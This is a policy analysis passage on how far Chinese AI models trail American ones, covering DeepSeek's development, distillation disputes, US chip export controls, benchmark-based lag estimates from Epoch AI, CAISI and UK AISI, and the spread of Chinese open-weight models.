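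Even with these omissions, V3 was cheap to train. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) puts its training at 2,048 H800s for 56 days, about an eighth as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3 405B. But $5.6 million is closer to the cost of repeating the final run with a known method and existing data than to the cost of developing the method. The low figure is therefore better evidence that capability spreads to weaker actors than that a small company could lead.

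### From o1 to R1 in four months

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and R1 followed 130 days later. DeepSeek had a working version sooner, as its V3 report of December 2024 shows by describing how V3 was trained on the outputs of a model from the R1 series. DeepSeek had therefore reproduced the most important new method of the year within about three and a half months.

The true lag was longer than four months, because that interval starts at OpenAI's public release and OpenAI had been working on the method for some time before then. But OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek's researchers had already published the algorithm behind R1 early in 2024. The main thing DeepSeek learned from o1 was probably that this line of research would work.

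A leader can keep its code and data secret, but it can hardly sell a product without revealing that the product works. DeepSeek in turn revealed that R1 worked by releasing it, and also published the method, so every rival could use it.

New training methods may matter less now. DeepSeek reports that it used no new algorithm in the final training stages of V4.1 Flash. The improvements there came from automated systems that produce huge numbers of practice tasks and environments. A rival can read about such a system in a paper but still has to build it and get the chips to run it.

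### Papers, people and original research

DeepSeek has drawn heavily on published research. V4.1 uses a design that nearly halves the computation needed to read a prompt, and that design developed from YOCO, which outside researchers published in 2024. V4 uses Muon, a training algorithm from another group, and a modified version of a third group's scheme for connecting layers. These researchers are spread across companies and countries, and many would keep publishing regardless of what OpenAI or Anthropic decided to do.

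It is harder to say how much knowledge skilled people brought to Chinese developers from abroad. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers in 2025 and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Chinese universities seem to be DeepSeek's main source of talent, though former employees of American laboratories may have brought useful knowledge to other Chinese companies.

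DeepSeek's original research also helped it catch up. It developed the compressed attention memory and the expert-balancing method to do more with fewer and weaker chips, a problem that was less pressing for richer American companies. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, attributes China's catch-up to such algorithmic improvements and a strategy of "fast following". He reports that in 2022 some experts put the American lead at three years or more.

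### The distillation dispute

Distillation is a routine technique, and DeepSeek uses it on its own models. V3 learned from R1, and DeepSeek built V4 by training specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilling them into one. The dispute is over whether Chinese companies have done the same with American models, whose terms of service forbid it.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions by routing requests through third parties. That month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. On 23 April, the day before DeepSeek released V4, the White House accused China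 of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale.

DeepSeek says it has not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. That denial doesn't cover unintentional use, and the web pages DeepSeek trains on contain plenty of text that people generated with ChatGPT. Chow reports that Xi Jinping, China's leader, responded to the wider American accusations in July by calling for openness in AI development.

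The accusers have published conclusions and totals, but not the account logs that outsiders would need to check them. Large-scale distillation is plausible because it is cheap, hard to detect and very useful. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges, less than 1 percent, to DeepSeek and most of the rest to MiniMax. If those counts are right, copying Claude probably mattered much less to DeepSeek than to some of its Chinese rivals, although a few well-chosen exchanges can be more useful than many ordinary ones.

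R1-Zero is the best evidence that distillation isn't the whole explanation. DeepSeek rewarded it only for correct, properly formatted answers, and it could not have copied OpenAI's reasoning, which was kept hidden. The evidence is imperfect because the base model had presumably been trained on some ChatGPT output. Distillation probably helps more when a program can't easily check the answer, or when a model needs good examples to imitate for long tasks that use software tools.

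### Have export controls worked?

The United States introduced its export controls on 7 October 2022, and Nvidia responded with the H800. A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls (BIS, 2023), and the H800 became restricted too. DeepSeek could therefore have bought the H800s for its V3 cluster legally before that change. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether any of them fell under an export ban, according to The Straits Times.

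In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on chip-making equipment and other items. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 the Trump administration had effectively stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China under the 2023 rules. It allowed sales again in July, and in August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue.

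In January 2026 the government also made it easier to get a licence to export the much more powerful H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. It also caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number that its maker ships to American customers.

Beijing then held up the sales itself. In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large shipments to the mainland, according to Tehran Times' *Jensen Huang’s exit leaves a much bigger story unexplained*. That is nearly 300 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. If the report is right, China's own decision to favour domestic chipmakers partly caused its shortage in late 2026.

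Chinese companies could also rent the chips they couldn't buy. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025) that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was among the largest customers of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He added that much of the new data-centre capacity in Malaysia was for Chinese companies. This was not necessarily illegal. BIS had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

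Smuggling is harder to measure. The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. American and Singaporean officials have worried that it passed some of the chips to Chinese buyers, according to a CNN report cited in The Indian Express' *Nvidia's China loophole?* Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Singapore's investigation into suspected false declarations in server purchases remains open.

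On 16 November 2026, BIS moved to restrict the renting of computing power. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November and also removed an earlier control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It can also apply to chips that are already installed if a data centre starts using them for such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

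The threshold equals the peak power of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). V3's cluster was 2.7 times as large. A company just below the limit could still repeat the V3 run, but in five months instead of two. Judging by active parameters and training tokens, V4-Pro needed about three times as much computation as V3, so training it on 750 H100s would take well over a year. The rule should therefore obstruct new frontier models far more than copies of old ones. A Chinese company might also rent a smaller amount of computing from each of several unconnected data centres, which would be enough to serve customers but awkward for one large training run.

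Critics say the whole policy of US chip export controls has failed. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called it "a failure" in May 2025, according to SHINE's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*. He argued that the controls had spurred Chinese chipmakers on and helped to cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from nearly 95 percent to 50. Huang had a commercial interest in selling chips to China, and Nvidia's smaller share does not mean that China has as much computing power as it would have had without the controls. But he is right that they failed if their purpose was to preserve a lead of several years.

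Export controls have probably slowed DeepSeek to some extent. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". Huawei said that DeepSeek used its Ascend chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's, for part of V4's training. Even so, Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported in June that Chinese chipmakers could run models but were struggling with training them, which is much harder. DeepSeek has since published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. If they are right, the controls will slow DeepSeek less at about the time some developers expect AI to take over much of AI research.

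No one can say how many months the controls have added to the US lead, because Chinese developers have never had to do without foreign chips. They first had stockpiles, then rented capacity, and then occasionally got permission to buy. The November rule may provide a better test. If BIS enforces it and a lack of chips is holding Chinese developers back, they should fall further behind over the next year or two. If they keep pace despite enforcement, either Huawei has made up the shortfall or computing power mattered less than most people in Washington believe.

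### What would continue if the leader paused

A pause by the leading developer would not stop its followers' research, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers does not require a stronger model to imitate. A pause would also not affect the supply of Chinese graduates, the output of Huawei's factories, or the work of academics and rival companies that publish their methods. Some of the leader's researchers might leave for companies that were still training models.

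A leader that stopped training but kept selling access to its best model would still be supplying followers with examples for distillation, and they could keep using these until they came close to that model's level. To prevent this, the leader would have to cut off suspicious customers or withdraw the model, which would cost far more revenue than a pause in training. Followers could not distil models it had never released unless someone stole the weights.

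Followers would no longer be able to learn from the leader's new discoveries, including models like o1 that show which ideas are worth pursuing. They would have to find out which ideas work by running many expensive experiments themselves, and with fewer chips they could run fewer of them. This is the best reason to expect the catch-up time to exceed the lag.

In Gan's twelve-month scenario, the follower gets most of its progress from the leader. Nobody has measured the real share, but DeepSeek's record of original work suggests it may be lower than Gan assumes, at least for the strongest Chinese companies. If so, a leader that paused would have less than a year before the follower caught up.

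## How far behind are the Chinese models?

How long a leader can pause without losing its lead depends first on how far ahead it is. Measurements made in 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American models on release. Press estimates have varied more. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) claimed that Moonshot's new model had "all but erased" the American lead. By November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) was reporting that the gap might grow to nine months. Some of the disagreement is about the models, but much of it comes from comparing different quantities.

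### Why a percentage is not a lead

In October 2026 Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, put the gap between US and Chinese models at a record low of 3 percent, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. He used scores from LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, about 3 percent below the 83.4 scored by Anthropic's best model. Lea put the gap at about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year.

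To convert those scores into a lead in months, one would need to know when an American model first scored 81.1 on the same version of the test. DeepSeek was about a month behind if that happened in August and almost a year behind if it happened the previous autumn, though the gap in scores would be 3 percent either way. The gap is also larger when measured in points lost. V4.1 Flash lost 18.9 points out of 100, 14 percent more than the 16.6 lost by Anthropic's model. Lea himself warned that such rankings shift. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

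Percentages are even less useful on a scale whose zero is arbitrary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, the index gave the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 126 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, a score of 159. By percentage, GPT-4 is only 21 percent behind a model that came out three years later.

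The same problem affects the best-known academic figure. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) quoted Stanford's 2026 AI Index as saying that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. The Index also said that first place in the rankings had passed back and forth between American and Chinese models since early 2025. But Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. A Chinese model can top one ranking without leading across a wide range of tests.

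### Turning points into months

If the frontier rises steadily on some index, the conversion is simple:

lag in months = 12 × (gap in points / points the frontier gains in a year)

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier on its index has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model 5 points behind has a lag of 12 × 5/14, or 4.3 months. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the rate rose by 90 percent in April 2024, so before then a 5-point gap would have meant a lag of about eight months.

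The frontier rises in jumps, whenever a developer releases a better model, so a model's lag depends on how it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. That is above OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier. Its lag was therefore eight months counting from the release of the model it had matched, or five counting from the day the frontier moved past it. Three days later, GPT-5.5 Pro raised the frontier to 159.4, which put K2.6 behind by 7.8 points, or 6.6 months when converted to time. All three answers are defensible, and people who quote a lag rarely say which method they used.

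The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range equal to about nine months of frontier progress. Comparisons between two models are more reliable than this suggests, because much of the error affects both in the same direction, but a one-month change in the measured lag may still be only measurement error.

### Epoch's two lags

Epoch estimates separately how far behind Chinese models and open-weight models are. The two groups only partly overlap. Alibaba keeps the weights of some of its strongest Qwen models private, while OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some of their smaller models.

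Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that open-weight models had lagged the best models by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026 it reported a lag of four months for the year so far. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To test significance, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the index. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model beat the earlier leader in at least 5 percent of the samples.

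This rule is generous to open models, because one can score lower in nineteen samples out of twenty and still count as level. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap, which does not depend on the rule, was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of nearly seven months. The often-quoted four months is therefore at the low end of what Epoch's data support.

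The generous rule may partly explain why Epoch finds a lag of three months for open models but seven for Chinese ones. Another likely reason is that Meta was publishing strong open-weight models in 2023 and 2024, when Chinese developers were further behind.

The most recent general estimate is close to Epoch's older one. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. It said researchers would expect a lag of about 13 months based on computing power alone.

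### What government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests of Chinese models. In autumn 2025 NIST announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones. That November CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but found that it also lagged. CAISI gave its clearest figure on 1 May 2026, putting DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

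CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. It estimates a capability for every model and a difficulty for every task, choosing the values that best fit the pattern of successes and failures. The chance of success is then

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − capability)/400))

V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task of difficulty 800, V4-Pro would succeed half the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent of the time. The lag is eight months because the American model that V4-Pro most resembled, GPT-5, was released eight months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the day before V4-Pro, which widened the capability gap considerably but did not change the lag.

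The overall result hides large differences between tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 96 | 90 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81 | 74 | 7 |
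| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 46 | 33 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 44 | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 32 | 39 |

Someone who chose only the first four tests could honestly report that DeepSeek had almost caught up.

CAISI is an American agency, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, so readers might suspect it of choosing tests that make those models look weak. CAISI says it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

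CAISI later found a smaller gap. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model, released on 16 June, had overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. Its cyber skills, meaning its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only four months before GLM-5.2.

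The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar gap in cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro with older closed models and concluded that the two open-weight models were four to seven months behind. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

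UK AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than the headline range. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. But attacks of this length are closer to the sustained work that makes a model dangerous, and the Chinese models were further behind on them.

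Kimi K3, released a few weeks later, improved on the best earlier Chinese models but did not catch up with the American ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. On another test, the leading American models were able to run any code they chose on the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 never did. The two institutes called the results preliminary and did not use them to estimate a lag in months.

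### Why the real gap may be larger

A test is saturated when the leading models score nearly 100 percent on it. It can barely measure further improvement in those models, so the followers' scores catch up whether or not their abilities do. The mathematics tests in CAISI's table are saturated.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, by training on similar problems or choosing the version that scores best. The surest way to detect this is to use questions that no developer has seen. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but on *PortBench*, which is private, it did slightly worse than V4-Pro and far worse than Opus 4.6. *How far behind are open models*, a May 2026 essay by the people who run the WeirdML test, compared a set of public tests with a completely separate set of private ones. The trend was essentially the same in both,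 but the gap between open and closed models was almost twice as large on the private tests. If the same is true of Epoch's four-month estimate, the gap would be nearly eight months, which is what CAISI measured for V4-Pro.

A developer's own comparisons tend to be the most flattering. CAISI calculated that the results DeepSeek published for V4-Pro implied a lag of about two months, though DeepSeek's own written estimate was three to six months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared results on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with Kimi K3. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. American companies also choose which benchmarks to publish. Axios's claim that K3 had nearly erased the lead rested largely on one independent ranking, Arena's ranking for building the visible parts of websites.

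Even some Chinese experts who stress China's progress see the weakness found in private tests. Yu Xiaohui, who used to run a Chinese government research academy for information technology, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months, down from two to three years before DeepSeek. The state-run paper gives no method for his estimate.

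Public tests also miss models that a developer has finished but not released. Epoch AI lists this as a reason its own estimate may be too low, since the leading American laboratories sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The effect on the lag depends on how long each side waits:

real lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

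Suppose the public lag is seven months, and American developers wait four months to release a finished model while Chinese developers wait one. The real lag would then be ten months. If both sides wait equally long, the delays cancel out and the real lag is also seven months. Outsiders don't know either delay, and Chinese companies may have strong unreleased models too.

If the leader postpones a release for safety reasons but keeps training, the gap looks smaller in public even though the leader has lost none of its lead. The public may conclude that the leader's caution is letting the follower catch up. If the leader also stops training, its real lead does start to shrink, but you can't tell from public scores which of the two is happening.

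CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 give some idea of the size of the effect, because they included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. The best publicly released model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 41 percent, and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. Including the restricted model widened the gap from about 20 points to 36.

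### Why the real gap may be smaller

Some testing errors make Chinese models look worse than they are. People who run private tests don't want to send their questions to a Chinese company's servers, so they often pay another company to host the model. That company may run it badly, and *How far behind are open models* warns that this may inflate the measured gap. CAISI avoids the problem by running the models on its own servers.

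Small choices in how testers run a model also affect its score. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. UK AISI did not try to find the best settings for the Chinese models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. When outsiders test the public versions of American models on hacking tasks, safety filters can lower their scores. CAISI and UK AISI tested without those filters.

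Most comparisons also allow each model about the same amount of text to work with, although Chinese models usually cost much less to run. On tasks that both models could solve reliably, UK AISI calculated a cost per task of $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro. The same budget would buy more than forty attempts by V4-Pro for every one by Opus. When it is easy to tell whether an attempt has worked, as with breaking into a computer, the extra attempts might make up for several months of lag. They would help much less with a task that the model can't do at all.

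These errors are probably smaller than the ones that make Chinese models look less far behind than they are. CAISI guards against most of the former and still finds lags of six to eight months, whereas nobody outside the companies can correct for models that remain secret.

### Has the gap changed since January 2025?

The popular index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, has changed its method too often to show a trend. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied version 4.1 of the index to every model. GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level the best closed models had reached 3.4 months earlier, and the leading model scored 60. By late September the top score was 58, despite newer and stronger models, because version 4.3 was harder. The best Chinese open-weight model then scored about 46. Both September scores came after the version change, so they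 should be comparable with each other but not with June's. In November, after another change of method, Ahmed reported 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gaps of 9, 12 and 18 points were measured on three different scales, so nobody can infer from them that the lead doubled in five months.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, Chinese models | 7 months on average, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 6.5 months, December 2026 (80,000 Hours) | Little or none |
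| General ability, open models | 3 months, January 2023–October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, January–May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Slightly wider |
| General ability, one Chinese model at a time | 8 months, V4-Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | 6 months, GLM-5.2, June 2026 (CAISI) | Perhaps narrower |
| Cyber skills, open models | 6–10 months, January–September 2025 (UK AISI) | 4–7 months, April–June 2026 (UK AISI) | Narrower |
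| LiveBench score | 15 percent, early 2026 (The Straits Times) | 3 percent, October 2026 (The Straits Times) | Narrower, but not a lag |

Every lag in the table is under a year, and most of the measurements come from a period when American export controls were in force. That supports the pessimists' claim that leads are short. The measures aren't fully independent, because several use some of the same public tests and the same few models, but none of them suggests that China has caught up.

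Whether the lag is growing or shrinking depends heavily on the starting point. January 2025 was an unusually good month for China because R1 appeared about four months after o1-preview, matching the shortest lag in Epoch's record. The lag has grown slightly since then but has shrunk since 2023. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of WeirdML results, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4's ability.

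The gap also changed a lot within 2025. In Epoch AI's scores, a Qwen model released that July was roughly two points below the best American models. GPT-5 about doubled the gap two weeks later. By mid-December it was nearly eight points, and it was still nearly eight in late April 2026, after the releases of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's average gap for open models rose only from 7 points to 8, but the scale changed between those two figures. In October 2025 Epoch described 7 points as the distance between o3 and GPT-5, which are less than 3 points apart in its later scores. The average gap therefore probably widened by more than one point.

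UK AISI has the best evidence of narrowing, because it tested older and newer models on the same set of short tasks. But its evidence covers only cyber skills and two recent Chinese models, and the narrowing may not have lasted. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that a separate cyber index put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October. In September, Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a very different task, working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

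UK AISI had also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. On 1 December, 80,000 Hours still expected China to have a model as good as Mythos "within months". If no Chinese developer had one privately, the lag at that level of ability was more than seven months and growing.

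## What do open-weight releases change?

When a Chinese developer matches Mythos, it may well publish the weights. Rival developers could then study the model and build on it, which would help them reach the frontier sooner. Thousands of people who could never have trained such a model could also use it.

Arguments about open models often confuse the help they give rival developers with the spread of finished capability. Help for rivals affects how long a leader can pause without losing its lead. Only the spread of finished capability bears directly on the pessimists' claim that ever weaker actors will gain the means to do great harm.

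### What a download gives

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own or rented machines, train it further on their own examples, and remove its safeguards. The developer can't recall it. Cheung and Wang (2026) add in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that once people have altered the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they went.

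Running the largest models is expensive. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, and processing text would take more. Webster writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A user can avoid buying that hardware by paying a company to host the model, but the host may keep records or cut off a suspicious customer, so a criminal would have less privacy than if they ran a downloaded copy themselves.

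Training the next model is far harder. The weights reveal a model's structure, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that the training data, the systems that prepare it and the training code usually stay private. It cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A run that size would take a thousand H100s about nineteen months at 40 percent of their peak speed, and their owner would still have to hire people who knew how to train such a model.

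A release therefore gives other developers a limited head start. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a base model from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. That let it skip the most expensive stage of training. Companies near the frontier, including American ones, gain mainly from the ideas. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, reports in *Two Loops* (2026) that some Chinese advances in model design and training have become industry standards. OpenAI and Anthropic can adopt these while publishing little in return, so it isn't obvious that Chinese openness narrows the gap between the two countries.

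How dangerous a ready-made capability is depends partly on who gets it. Webster notes that the alarming results Anthropic announced for Mythos came from a skilled security team using the model, with enormous computing resources, to look for flaws. He leaves open whether any group that wants to attack China already has the skill and hardware and lacks only a better model. Even if few such groups exist today, there may be more later, because models that do more of the work themselves require less skill from their users. Kimi K3 has already completed UK AISI's simulated network attack, though only once.

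### How widely people use Chinese open models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. The report also counted derivatives, which are models people make by training an existing one further, and measured usage on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many models.

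| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads, Chinese models | 97 million, March 2025 | 1.15 billion, March 2026 |
| Total downloads, American models | 177 million, March 2025 | 723 million, March 2026 |
| Chinese share of new derivatives | 10 percent, November 2023 | 70 percent, February 2026 |
| Chinese share of open-model use on OpenRouter | 2.8 percent, late 2024 | 72.7 percent, January 2026 |

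Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated software, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds only one to the total. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Kimi K3 is at least 280 times as large as any of these. Alibaba's Qwen family, whose small models are especially popular, supplied 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models. Most of these downloads are therefore of small, cheap models that are nowhere near the frontier.

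OpenRouter's figures are better evidence about the stronger models, because they measure how much text the models process. In November 2026 Chinese models took the top four places in its ranking for the previous 30 days, with DeepSeek first, according to Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*. The newspaper is owned by the Chinese state, but it was citing the platform's public ranking. OpenRouter probably attracts developers who compare prices, so its users may favour Chinese models more than other businesses do.

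Researchers also use Chinese models heavily. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among scientific papers using a single family of models, Chinese families made up 60.5 percent of the open-weight choices. Qwen appeared in 22 percent of these papers, and OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS, in 0.7 percent. In business, Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service agent, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, and the delivery company DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families for internal use.

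This record supports part of the pessimists' claim. People who can't train a large model can now run one that was roughly at the frontier about half a year earlier, if they can pay for the hardware. But the popularity of open models isn't evidence that they are dangerous, and nobody is publicly known to have used one to cause a catastrophe yet.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Releasing a model openly is good advertising for its developer. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open releases after R1 made DeepSeek famous. Li Zixuan, who directs product strategy at Z.ai, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that a Chinese company also has to be open to enter the American market, where "people just don't accept your API". An API lets customers send requests to a model on its developer's servers. American businesses may refuse to send their data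 to China but will run a Chinese model on American machines.

A chip shortage makes open releases more attractive to Chinese developers. Webster explains that Chinese startups struggle to serve customers while training their next models. If they publish the weights, other companies can run the models for many of those customers, and Moonshot and Alibaba have started asking such companies for a share of the revenue. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. USCC argues that openness helps Chinese developers stay near the frontier despite this gap, because outsiders who adopt the models also improve them.

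The Chinese government has its own reasons to support open-weight releases. Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to a model whose weights are public. Banks, ministries and the armed forces can run it offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Free models also earn China goodwill abroad. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which promises to help developing countries obtain AI. The Chinese legal scholar Zhang Huibin expects countries that receive open models to accept Chinese technical standards too. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) adds another motive, which is to undercut American companies that charge for access to closed models.

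Most of these reasons have little to do with how fast American developers are moving, so an American pause wouldn't remove them. But they do depend on China being behind, because a company with the world's best model would have less need to give it away to get noticed and could charge more for access.

### Are Chinese developers closing up?

Not all Chinese models have been open. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba sold access to the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 without publishing its weights, which looked like a retreat from open releases, but it published the weights of its top model again with Qwen 3.8. Webster thinks Alibaba most likely withheld the earlier model for commercial reasons, since it runs a large cloud business and has more capacity than a startup to serve customers itself.

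Beijing's position is less clear. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both open source and better safeguards against losing control of AI. Earlier that month, Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, open or closed, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Chinese scholars were meanwhile proposing tiered rules for releasing models. In one version, by Chen Bing of Nankai University, developers could release ordinary models after filing paperwork, frontier models would need a security assessment, and the most sensitive models would generally stay closed.

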